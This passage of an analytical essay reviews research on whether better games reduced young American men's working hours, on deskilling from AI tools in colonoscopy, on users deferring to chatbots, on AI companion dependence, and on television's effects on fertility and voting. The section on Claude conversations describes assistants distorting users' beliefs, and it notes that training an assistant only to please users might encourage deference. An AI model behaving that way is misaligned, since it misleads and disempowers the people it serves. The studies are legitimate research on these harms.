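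He divides his time so that the last hour of each activity is worth the same to him. When he gets more free time, he therefore gives most of it to the activities he tires of slowly. A "leisure Engel curve" describes this relationship between total free time and the time spent on one activity. Its slope is

β = η / (average η, weighted by time spent)

When a man's free time increases by 1 per cent, he spends β per cent more time on a given activity. If β is above 1, the activity takes up a larger share of his free time as his free time increases, and Aguiar and colleagues call it a leisure luxury.

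They estimated β from the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people how they spent the whole previous day. Because a single day is a poor measure of a person's habits, they sorted 6,780 young men into 281 groups by education, industry, region and period, and averaged time use within each group. The groups had different amounts of free time, partly because the 2008 recession hit some states and industries harder than others.

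| Activity | β for men aged 21 to 30 |
|---|---|
| Computer leisure, including games and social media | 2.48 |
| Television, films and streaming | 1.19 |
| Other leisure, such as reading, exercise and hobbies | 0.97 |
| Sleep, meals and personal care beyond seven hours a day | 0.76 |
| Socialising | 0.46 |

With 10 per cent more free time, a typical young man would spend about 25 per cent more time at the computer and less than 5 per cent more with friends. Women and older men would spend only about 14 to 18 per cent more time at the computer.

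These estimates assume that groups with more free time aren't also fonder of games. If they are, the true β for computer leisure is lower than 2.48, and better games explain more of the rise in playing than Aguiar and colleagues concluded.

### More free time or better games

Young men's computer leisure rose from 3.3 hours a week in 2004–7 to 6.1 in 2014–17, a gain of 2.7 hours before rounding. Aguiar and colleagues report this as a 60 per cent rise because they measure changes in logarithms, but the ordinary percentage increase is about 83 per cent.

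To find out how much of the rise came from extra free time, they needed an activity whose quality had probably not changed. They chose sleep, meals and personal care, which rose by 6.7 per cent. Since β is 3.3 times as high for computer leisure (2.48 / 0.76), free time alone should have raised computer leisure by 3.3 × 6.7, or about 22 per cent. They credit the rest to better technology:

60 − 22 = 38 per cent

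A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. The men's total leisure rose by 2.3 hours a week, less than their computer leisure did, so they must have spent less time on all other leisure combined. More free time alone would normally have increased other leisure too.

Better games make free time more valuable, and the increase depends on how much of a man's leisure they take up. For young men that share was 7.8 per cent. Aguiar and colleagues divide it by 1.19, their estimate of how strongly people's total leisure responds to its value, and multiply by the 38 per cent:

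0.078 / 1.19 × 38 = 2.5 per cent

An employer would have to pay 2.5 per cent more to make the men as willing to work as before. Other research suggests that a 1 per cent change in pay alters hours worked by about 0.86 per cent, so without the raise the men would work about 2.2 per cent less, or 50 fewer minutes a week.

Their actual hours fell by 4.5 per cent in the same survey. If employers would have hired anyone willing to work at the going wage, better computer leisure would explain nearly half of the decline and nearly three-quarters of the gap between younger and older men.

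The 2.2 per cent figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 4 per cent. Other plausible values for the elasticities give estimates from 1.5 to 5.2 per cent. In an earlier draft, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) estimated the fall at 1.5 to 3 per cent. Better technology explains a fall of 0.8 per cent among young women and none among older men.

During the recession, young men's working hours fell by about 10 per cent in two years, while their computer leisure rose by an hour a week. The method attributes only about a tenth of that fall to better technology, so it doesn't automatically treat a drop in men's work as an effect of games.

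### Better games or changed tastes

Quality (θ) and liking (ψ) appear in the formula only multiplied together, so if every young man became 10 per cent fonder of games, the data would look the same as if games had become 10 per cent better. Aguiar and colleagues state that they count any general shift in taste as technology. The 38 per cent could therefore include a preference shift of the kind the first step of the argument requires, or it could include no such shift.

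Prices provide a rough independent check on how much the technology improved. After adjustment for quality, US prices for games and computers fell by at least 13 per cent a year relative to other goods. Aguiar and colleagues combine this with spending data to estimate that the technology improved by 3.6 per cent a year. With the elasticities in their main calculation, about 1.5 per cent a year would have been enough to produce the extra gaming, so better products could explain all of it without any change in taste. But Aguiar and colleagues treat the price-based estimate only as a guide, and they also use it to argue that the elasticities may differ from those in their main calculation.

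The model also leaves out habit. It assumes that the pleasure a man gets from a game this week does not depend on how much he played last year, because a survey that interviews each person about a single day can't show whether it does. The paper acknowledges that habit could matter. A man who loses his job in a recession might start playing to fill the time, become skilled, and so enjoy games more. He would then be harder to tempt back when employers start hiring again. This is close to Stigler and Becker's account of the music listener, and it is the clearest way a temporary loss of work could cause a lasting loss of interest in working.

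### Other explanations for the fall in work

In *The Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, Abraham and Kearney (2020) reviewed the 2017 draft along with many other explanations for falling employment. They found the mechanism plausible but objected that the estimates rest on many assumptions nobody can verify. No region got good games years before another, so researchers had no natural experiment to use instead.

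They also asked why older men, who could buy the same games, had not changed their behaviour. Perhaps young men today feel less ashamed of being out of work and playing games at their parents' house. In 2012–15, 67 per cent of young men without jobs lived with a parent or close relative, up from 46 per cent in 2000–03. If shame used to keep some of them in work, a decline in shame could have reduced their working hours even if games had stayed the same.

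In *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, Kimbrough (2019) looked for evidence of this in the same survey. Young men's gaming rose from 2.3 hours a week in 2003–05 to 4.0 in 2015–17, but their television time fell by more. The rise was concentrated among men who lived with their parents. They and other young men both started at about two hours a week, but by the end of the period those living with their parents averaged more than six hours, compared with under three for the others. Men born after 1985 also kept playing heavily until a slightly later age than those born just before them. Kimbrough thinks gaming has become more acceptable for men in their early twenties, and that employers' weaker demand for workers probably explains most of the fall in employment.

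The fall in television time is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. To test whether people give up games for good television, Aguiar and colleagues looked at days with major sports broadcasts. People watched almost 11 minutes more television on those days but spent no less time at the computer. Groups of young men who used computers more also watched slightly more television in their remaining leisure time.

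Kimbrough's most direct test compares men who had left a job within the past few months with men who still had one. If the first group had left work because of games, those men should have been playing a lot. They averaged 4.1 to 5.5 hours a week, depending on why they were not working, while employed men averaged 3.0. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that few men quit their jobs to play. It is weaker evidence against the model, in which better games could also make laid-off men slower to accept a new job. Kimbrough found that men who had been out of the labour force for longer played 10.4 hours a week. They may have developed a taste for games while out of work, or keen players may stay out longest. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't follow the same men over time.

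The economist Ernie Tedeschi also doubted that games mattered much. According to Quartz, Tedeschi could predict young men's hours well from economic factors common to workers of all ages. Young men had not recovered from the 2001 recession when the next one hit. Although games presumably did not get worse afterwards, young men's average working week rose again, from 29 hours in January 2010 to 33 in May 2017, according to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank.

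Aguiar and colleagues rejected weak demand for labor as the reason young men's working hours fell further than older men's, because the two groups' wages had moved in parallel. But a young man who expects no advancement from a job has less reason to accept it, even at the same starting wage.

Comparisons between countries also help test whether video games draw young men away from work. Between 2000 and 2016, the share of young men in work fell by about 10 percentage points in the United States but rose slightly in Japan, according to The Week's *The great video game scare of 2017*. The Manhattan Institute compared the four countries that spend the most on games per head. In Japan and the United Kingdom, the gap between younger and older men's employment was about the same as in 2000. In South Korea the gap had widened, but it began to widen in the early 1990s, well before online games took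 off.

These comparisons rule out a large effect that is the same everywhere, but not an effect of 2 per cent, which a change in pensions or a good year for exports could easily hide. They also use employment rates, which don't show when people keep their jobs but work fewer hours.

Better games probably reduced how much young American men worked, but by less than the recessions did. Even if Aguiar and colleagues are exactly right, games cut these men's work by less than an hour a week over more than a decade in which online gaming and smartphones became widespread.

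### Cheaper leisure in other countries

Over the past century, recreation has become cheaper and people have come to work fewer hours, which gives the mechanism more support. In *Cheap Thrills*, Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) fitted a model to data from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and found that falling recreation prices could explain a large part of the decline in hours. Few people would call that decline a loss of motivation, since much of it consisted of people choosing shorter weeks and longer holidays once they could afford to.

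Many feeds are free, so they undercut even cheap recreation. *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change* (Rachel, 2022) models products that people get in exchange for time and attention instead of money. Companies want that attention because it helps them build brands, so they invest in making leisure more attractive. Serving one more viewer costs them almost nothing, so a small industry can affect how a whole population spends its time. In the model, people work less, companies neglect other kinds of innovation, and society ends up worse off despite the free entertainment. This is the closest economists have come to linking engagement-driven media to work, but it is a theory of what could explain long-run trends, not a measurement of feeds' effects.

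As poorer countries develop, working hours fall sharply among the young and the old. An IMF article (2026) attributes this mainly to schools and pensions, not to a growing preference for leisure. A teenager in Kenya who stops working on the family farm to attend secondary school adds to the fall in hours, but may be making more effort than before. Falling hours among the world's young people are therefore poor evidence for the fourth step of the argument, which requires motivation to decline in most countries.

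### What people without work do all day

Americans aged 15 and over spent 37 minutes a day on games and leisure computing in 2025, up from 25 minutes in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Those aged 20 to 24 spent 65 minutes a day, or about seven and a half hours a week. Young men and women in Aguiar and colleagues' data for 2014–17 averaged a little over four hours a week, but they were slightly older and the data excluded most full-time students.

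The survey doesn't measure how much of this was short video. It groups social media with board games and other computer use, while Aguiar and colleagues count YouTube as television. It also records only a person's main activity, so if someone watches clips while eating or half-watching a film, the clips aren't counted. The true time spent on feeds could be much higher than these figures.

People without a job had 6.7 hours of leisure a day in 2025, and employed people had 4.2. The extra two and a half hours went mainly to television:

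| Activity | Employed | Not employed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 1.98 hours | 3.57 hours | 95 minutes |
| Games and leisure computing | 0.53 | 0.76 | 14 minutes |
| Reading | 0.18 | 0.40 | 13 minutes |
| Relaxing and thinking | 0.27 | 0.46 | 11 minutes |
| Socialising | 0.54 | 0.65 | 7 minutes |
| Sport and exercise | 0.32 | 0.39 | 4 minutes |

Most of these people had not lost a job. The group includes pensioners, students and parents at home. Americans over 65 watch more than four hours of television a day, regardless of what else is available.

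Young people who neither work nor study are a better guide. *How NEETs spend their time* (O'Rourke, 2026) uses diaries from 2021 to 2024 to examine Americans aged 16 to 24 who were not in education, employment or training. They spent 4.6 fewer hours a day on work and study than others their age. About half of those hours went to leisure instead, and about a quarter went to housework, errands and looking after other people.

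Men and women in this group differed widely from the averages. Women spent 3.5 hours a day on care and housework and 5.5 on leisure, while men spent 1.9 and 7.8. Nearly all of the men's extra leisure was gaming. The men were also alone for 7.8 hours a day, compared with 5.6 for other young men and 4.6 for the women. The men's lives look much as they would if the argument were right, but did not change very much while feeds were spreading. In 2003–06, before the iPhone, men in the same position already had 7.0 hours of leisure a day.

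Young men without jobs played games for 2.5 hours a week more in 2012–15 than in 2004–7, according to the Manhattan Institute. They also spent 4.7 hours more on job searches and education, and their total leisure fell, so the extra gaming does not mean that they had stopped trying. Quartz reports that they spent 14.1 hours a week looking for work or studying and 5.9 playing games. Only 4 per cent used a computer for recreation for more than six hours a day. By 2014–17, young men without jobs spent 12 hours a week on computer leisure of all kinds, more than they spent with friends, according to Aguiar and colleagues.

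### Both trends at once

If automation shortens the working week while AI improves entertainment, the model gives a more surprising answer than the argument's third step suggests. The following calculation is only an illustration. It starts from the average young man of 2014–17, who had 63.4 hours of leisure a week, 6.1 of them at the computer, and it treats everything else he did as a single activity. His hours must then satisfy

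total leisure = 6.1k / q^2.95 + 57.3 / q

where q is the value of one more free hour to him, set at 1 to begin with, and k measures the quality of computer leisure. The powers 2.95 and 1 are the values of η that Aguiar and colleagues' main figures imply for the two activities. Suppose that AI improves computer leisure as much as technology did from 2004 to 2017, which raises k from 1 to 1.47, and that automation takes away ten hours of his paid work, all of which become leisure.

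| Situation | Total leisure | Computer leisure | Value of one more free hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 63.4 hours | 6.1 hours | 100 |
| Better entertainment only | 63.4 | 8.1 | 104 |
| Ten hours less work only | 73.4 | 8.7 | 89 |
| Both | 73.4 | 11.3 | 92 |

The two trends reinforce each other in how he spends his time. Separately they add 2.0 and 2.6 hours of computer leisure, and together 5.2, slightly more than the sum. But the last column shows that losing work makes him keener to work. He already has more free time than he would have chosen, so another free hour is worth less to him, and he would accept a job at 11 per cent less pay than before. Better entertainment offsets only about a third of this effect. The calculation also ignores his lost income, which would make him keener still unless the government replaced his wages. This fits what happened when researchers offered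 work to idle refugees and long-term unemployed Austrians, most of whom wanted it.

If he can choose his hours and automation instead cuts his pay by 10 per cent, the pay cut would reduce the hours he wants to work by about 8.6 per cent, and the better entertainment would reduce them by about another 3 per cent. Being poorer would again make him want to work more. Aguiar and colleagues note that television improved quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, when employers' growing demand for workers could have hidden any effect on employment. Better entertainment matters more when many people are already unsure whether their job is worth doing, and automation could put more people in that position.

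Habit could also reverse the result. Since liking and quality enter the formula in the same way, a man who grows fonder of games has a higher k even if the games stay the same. For him to be no keener on work than he was at the start, computer leisure would have to absorb all ten extra hours and reach 16.1 a week. That requires a k of 2.64, about two and a half times the 2004–17 improvement on the logarithmic scale. Videos made for one viewer, an acquired taste, or a combination of the two might raise k that far. If an employer then offered him his old hours back, he would want about 11 per cent more pay than he used to earn. The third step of the argument depends on something like this happening to many people.

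Nobody knows how fast such a taste grows, or whether it fades when the work returns. In the experiment that paid people to use social media less, most of the effect soon faded, but they had cut down for only three weeks and their lives were otherwise unchanged. To measure what happens after a job disappears, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and record how much they played and which job offers they turned down.

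## What relying on AI assistants does to skill and initiative

People who keep their jobs might still lose motivation if they hand over to AI the parts of the work that took effort. Suppose a hospital administrator used to write a monthly report and now asks a chatbot for a draft. After a year she may write worse without it because she is out of practice. She may also find the reports duller now that she mostly checks them, and she may have stopped deciding what they should recommend.

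Any of these effects can occur without the others. Someone who relies on a satnav may forget how to read a map but still like travelling. The argument about motivation depends mainly on loss of interest and on deference, the habit of leaving decisions to the system. Loss of skill is relevant to that argument mostly when it makes an activity less rewarding, as it did for the out-of-practice footballer.

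### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on only some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

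Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were now missing about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would have found before.

However, the patients may have differed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose by 74 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall. They had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this could make a large difference.

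On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, 13 per cent more than on days without it but still a lower rate than before the software arrived. A randomised trial had found that the same software raises detection by about 20 per cent. If using it had damaged only the doctors' unaided work, the gap between days with and without AI should have been more than 20 per cent. A change in the patients would explain why both rates were low, but so would doctors becoming less careful with or without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may also exaggerate the software's benefit, because the doctors in them may do worse than usual when it is off.

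A Norwegian trial tested doctors again after removing the AI software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 13 doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across during 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
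| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The result is more convincing for the experienced doctors, because the others were still learning and ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the others also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once the software is gone. That would suggest the Polish doctors had become less vigilant rather than less able, and it would count against the argument's sixth step, which needs lasting changes. But few employers will remove a useful system, so even a reversible effect could continue for as long as people use the software. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed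 research on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such harm is.

Beginners may be at greater risk because they have no earlier skill to recover. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants did unfamiliar data science tasks. Those with an AI assistant did the tasks better, but they were worse at answering technical questions about what they had done and more confident in the AI's abilities. In a study of 52 novice programmers, those with AI understood the code less well and were not much faster.

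People can lose a skill without losing agency. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, losing a skill matters only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By this test, the administrator's loss of fluency might be harmless, unless she worked out what she thought by writing the report.

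### Losing interest in the task

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, asked people to write a 1,000-word creative piece with AI and compared three ways of dividing the work. In one, the AI came up with ideas, planned, drafted and edited, while the person mostly approved or rejected its output. People in this group were less satisfied, and their pieces were worse and less varied. All three groups took about the same amount of time.

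This fits the case of the administrator who is bored by checking drafts. But all three groups used AI, so the experiment shows that how people divide the work with AI affects their satisfaction, not that writing with AI is less satisfying than writing alone. A person can also dislike one afternoon's work without becoming less willing to start something else.

Research on students often suggests the opposite. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* (2026) cites reviews and experiments in which students became more motivated with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional teaching. Immediate help may make a hard subject feel manageable, so students keep going when they would otherwise have given up. Novelty could explain some of the gain, and students who are enthusiastic during a course with AI may not be enthusiastic about studying without it.

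Both effects may occur in the same workplace. *When does working with AI empower or entrap university faculty?* (2026) reports two studies in which university teachers who worked more with AI had more "harmonious passion" (working because they wanted to) but also more "obsessive passion" (working because they felt they had to). Teachers with more harmonious passion did more to reshape their jobs, while those with more obsessive passion did less. These are correlations, so driven people may just be quicker to adopt AI.

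Loss of interest might also explain the Polish results. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible for what they find. But they didn't measure any of this, and the doctors could have been just as motivated as before but expected the software to catch what they missed.

### Leaving decisions to the assistant

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, looked for deference in 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, would adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or would let it make important personal decisions for them. On a four-level scale, more than 95 per cent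 of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. In some cases, though, users said they had acted on a false belief or regretted taking the AI's advice.

| What the ratings indicate | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
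| User seems to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| User seems to have acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Milder deference was more common. The researchers analysed 13,172 conversations, about 0.9 per cent of the total, with a moderate or severe risk that the user was handing over personal decisions. Some users asked what to say to a romantic partner, sent the reply word for word, then came back for the next one. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of any kind. The rate was under 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

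Sharma and colleagues estimate that at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The study treats each conversation separately, so it doesn't show how many people are affected. If every user had the same 0.018 per cent chance of acting against their own values in each conversation, about 9 per cent of those who have ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, would do so at least once in a year (1 − 0.99982⁵²⁰). If a few troubled people account for most cases, the share would be far lower, but those people would act against their own values repeatedly.

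The counts of actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. They also cover only Claude, and a service designed for companionship might have much higher rates.

Users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later said things like "it wasn't me" and that they should have trusted their intuition. This regret suggests that they still preferred to speak for themselves, even though their behaviour had changed. Users who came to believe in a conspiracy against them mostly had no regrets, but the change was in their beliefs. Neither result is evidence that preferences shifted, though both show a loss of agency, because these people were acting on someone else's words or on a false belief.

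Deference can be reasonable. Patients defer to doctors, and a person who knows little about tax may be wise to follow an assistant's advice. The administrator would lose agency only if the chatbot's recommendations differed from those she would have made on reflection, or if she could no longer tell whether they did.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June. New models came out around then, but the people giving ratings may also have changed, or become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Conversations with these risks got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a much lower share, presumably because those users had noticed that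 they had done so.

A company that trained its assistant only to please users might therefore encourage deference, much as a feed trained on clicks can encourage compulsive watching. Sharma and colleagues tested for this effect with a standard preference model, a program trained to predict which reply people would like. Theirs was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over, generated several replies to each, and used the model to choose the best. This did little to change how common disempowering replies were, so ordinary training might neither worsen the problem much nor reduce it much.

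### Companions and compulsive use

Some people use AI for company rather than for work. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of almost 600 American users of apps that offer an AI friend. Those who were lonely or afraid of other people's judgment showed more signs of addiction to the app. In an earlier part of the same research, users said their AI friends made them feel less lonely, were always available and tended to agree with them.

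A survey that questions each person once can't show whether AI companions make people lonely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them try an AI companion, as do a quarter of the other 800. Even if the companion has no effect, 33 per cent of the 300 users will be lonely, compared with 14 per cent of the 700 non-users. If it cured a quarter of its lonely users, 25 per cent of users would still be lonely, and it would still look harmful. Such surveys also can't show whether people's preferences have changed, because there are no earlier answers to compare with.

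Studies that follow people over time give somewhat better evidence. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe one that tracked nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. People who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But comparing heavy and light users has a similar weakness, since someone having a bad month may see fewer friends and also talk to a chatbot more.

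Estimates of compulsive AI use depend heavily on the definition. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, adapted the criteria for gaming disorder into a questionnaire about generative AI and gave it to two samples of about 1,500 and 1,400 people in China and the United States. They estimate that 5 to 10 per cent use it problematically, in a pattern that looked most like that of gamers who play to escape distress. They avoid calling it addiction, and note that psychiatrists do not recognise dependence on a useful tool as an addiction in itself.

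In the Claude study, by contrast, about 0.3 per cent of conversations involved moderate or severe emotional attachment. This is hard to compare with the earlier figure because that one counts people rather than conversations, and because most people don't use Claude for company.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) read 334 posts and comments from Reddit users who discussed being hooked on chatbots. Some used them for role-play to escape from their lives, some for companionship, and others to pursue one question after another. A common attraction was getting exactly what they asked for with almost no effort. Critics of personalised video fear something similar, though chatbot users say what they want instead of leaving a system to infer it. Shen and colleagues sought out people who felt addicted, so the posts help to explain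 compulsive use but can't show how common it is.

### Have safety researchers overlooked this?

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI researchers have neglected the harm AI may do to people's thinking and mental health. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for terms related to various risks. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with harm to people's thinking or mental health, while more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety of some kind. From 2022 to 2025, they found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction, one of which warned of "digital heroin". AI companies' technical documents also contained little about these subjects.

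Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several explanations. Laws require companies to address discrimination and illegal content, but rarely dependence. A researcher can recognise an abusive reply by reading it, while lost skill becomes apparent only over months. Companies also have little financial reason to make people use their products less. The two also think academic researchers have largely followed the industry's priorities.

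The count probably exaggerates the neglect. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for work on deskilling using the terms "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so they would miss a paper about "skill formation" or "critical thinking" that used none of those terms. They also searched mostly technical conferences, but much of the relevant research appears elsewhere. The Polish study, for example, was published in a medical journal. They accept that their search shows trends rather than exact numbers. Anthropic's involvement in the study of Claude conversations also shows that at least one company is now paying some attention.

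A shortage of papers on a risk doesn't show how serious the risk is. Chalkidis and Søgaard base their case that it is serious on studies of deskilling and addiction, and they acknowledge that most of these are self-report surveys taken at a single point in time. They call the evidence early but think it justifies much more research, which seems reasonable.

Some of these studies also suggest that passive use does more harm than active use. The novice programmers lost the most understanding when they used the assistant passively, and people in the writing experiment did worst when they mostly approved the AI's output. Another study found that the effect on learning differed between students who engaged critically with AI and those who used it passively.

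AI assistants could also make people more ambitious. Someone who has never programmed may try to build an app because an assistant will answer repeated questions at any hour. Some Upwork freelancers have similarly used AI to take on more complex work. People who use AI this way may already be more determined than most.

The effect on skill therefore depends largely on which kind of help people ask for. A student can ask the same chatbot to explain a proof or to write it out, and having it written out is easier the night before a deadline. An administrator has even less reason to ask for an explanation instead of a finished report, because her employer wants the report, not the practice she would get from writing it.

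## Whether whole populations have changed

The argument's fourth step is about the total change across most of the world. Researchers can't calculate that by multiplying the effect on one person by the number of people, because people respond to one another. If the hospital administrator stops writing her own reports, a colleague might take over the difficult ones and keep the skill in the department, or the whole office might start copying her and lose it.

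### From one person to a population

Effects on individuals can cancel out. Suppose that videos of expert climbers inspire half of a feed's users to try something difficult and discourage the other half, who decide they will never be that good. The users' average willingness to make an effort could then stay the same even though every user has changed. Effects can also fade. When researchers paid people to use social media less, most of the effect was gone six weeks after the payments ended.

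But effects can also grow as people copy each other. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish the influence of how most people behave ("descriptive norms") from the influence of what most people value ("injunctive norms"). If three of the lapsed footballer's friends also start staying at home on Thursdays, he sees fewer people playing, fewer people disapprove when he doesn't turn up, and the matches themselves get worse.

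Suppose that a new app leads everyone in a town to spend 10 minutes a week less on clubs, sport and other things that residents organise themselves. Suppose also that for every minute by which other people cut down, each person cuts a further half-minute. The first 10 minutes then lead to another 5, those lead to another 2.5, and so on. If d is the direct effect and c is the share of a change that people pass on, the total is

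d + cd + c²d + … = d / (1 − c)

which is 20 minutes in this case. The total depends heavily on c:

| Share passed on (c) | Total cut per person |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7 minutes |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |

A negative c means people partly make up for each other, as when a volunteer does an extra shift because someone else has dropped out. If c reaches 1, the cuts keep growing until the clubs close. A club that needs a minimum number of members, such as a football team, may close sooner.

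An experiment on a single resident would measure only the first 10 minutes. The small effects in most experiments on social media users are therefore compatible with a large effect on a population, but only if c is high. Measuring c directly is difficult because friends tend to be alike already and to live through the same events.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing whole towns. If a medium reaches one town several years before it reaches a similar one, the difference between the towns includes any effect of neighbours copying each other. Economists have found several natural experiments of this kind with television, in which mountains or political favours, rather than viewers' tastes, largely determined who could watch what.

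### Television and family life

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 per cent, and much of the country watched the evening soap operas of one network, Globo.

In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) suspected a connection between the two because families in the soap operas were far smaller than the families watching them. In 115 Globo soap operas from 1965 to 1999, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 per cent had one.

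Globo's signal reached different areas in different years. Governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so the network's arrival in an area probably had little to do with whether families there were already getting smaller. La Ferrara and colleagues used census data to compare births before and after the signal arrived. Where Globo was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.6 percentage points (6 per cent) lower, about the same as the effect of two more years of education. In a later draft, La Ferrara and colleagues found that births started to fall only once Globo had arrived.

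The content of the programmes seems to have mattered more than the time spent watching. A second network, which relied on imports from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on births. Parents who could receive Globo were more likely to name their children after characters in that year's soap operas. Births also fell more among women close in age to the main female characters, and in the years just after soap operas about people rising in society. The effect was largest among women aged 35 to 44 and not significant among those under 25, so women seem to have stopped having children at a younger age rather than started later.

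La Ferrara and colleagues describe television as shaping preferences, and they may be right, since the arrival of a signal did not change the cost of raising a child. But the soap operas may instead have changed women's beliefs, by convincing them that small families do better or that nobody would disapprove of one. The census did not record attitudes, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The effect, a 6 per cent fall, was also only about a tenth of the decline that halved Brazil's birth rate.

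The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied whether cable television changed attitudes in India. They used a survey of 2,700 households in 180 villages, conducted in 2001, 2002 and 2003. Cable arrived in 21 of the villages during the survey, and they compared changes there with changes in the other villages. They reported that within a year of cable's arrival, women had become less tolerant of wife-beating and less keen on having sons, had fewer children and had more say at home, and that more young girls were going to school.

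Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, repeated Jensen and Oster's analysis with the original data and code and got mostly the same results, but they found almost no effect on women with no education, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. One of the six questions about wife-beating differed from the one Jensen and Oster had described, and the result became only marginally significant when Iversen and Palmer-Jones left it out. When they counted only whether a woman rejected wife-beating in every situation, cable made no difference.

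They also point out that 21 villages are too few to detect effects of this size reliably, which makes it more likely that the significant results were due to chance. The speed of the change worried them too, because something else might have reached the villages at the same time as cable. Women may also have learned from television which answers educated interviewers would approve of, without changing their preferences or beliefs.

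In the replication, some of the changes also appeared in homes without a television. This may suggest peer influence, but people without a television can also watch at a neighbour's house. Among uneducated women with no television at home, 38 per cent watched at least once a week in villages with cable, compared with 7 per cent in villages without it.

In Brazil, the effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women, while in India it was limited to women with some education. Either result would have been hard to predict just from knowing that television had arrived.

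Most people would welcome the changes that Jensen and Oster reported, and many Brazilian women were presumably glad to have the number of children they chose. A medium can therefore influence a population without harming it, though some writers worry about the long-term effects of falling birth rates. Women who make more of the decisions at home have also gained agency, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about feeds.

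### Television and public life

Research from Italy fits the argument better. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a national television network, Mediaset, by taking over local stations and rival networks. It showed soap operas, action series, cartoons, quizzes and sport, and had no news programmes until 1991. The state broadcaster mainly showed news, educational programmes and political discussion.

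Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, obtained the location and power of all 1,710 Mediaset transmitters operating in 1985, when about half of Italians could get a good signal. They calculated how strong the signal was in each municipality and how strong it would have been without hills. By adjusting for the hill-free signal and comparing places within the same small area, they could isolate differences in signal caused by the landscape.

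When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party's vote share was 0.85 percentage points higher for each extra standard deviation of Mediaset signal strength a place had in 1985. Almost everyone could watch Mediaset by 1990, so Durante and colleagues were in effect comparing places that had received about seven years of pure entertainment with those that had received about four. If the effect grows by the same amount each year, the network's entertainment programmes raised the party's national vote share by about 1.5 percentage points.

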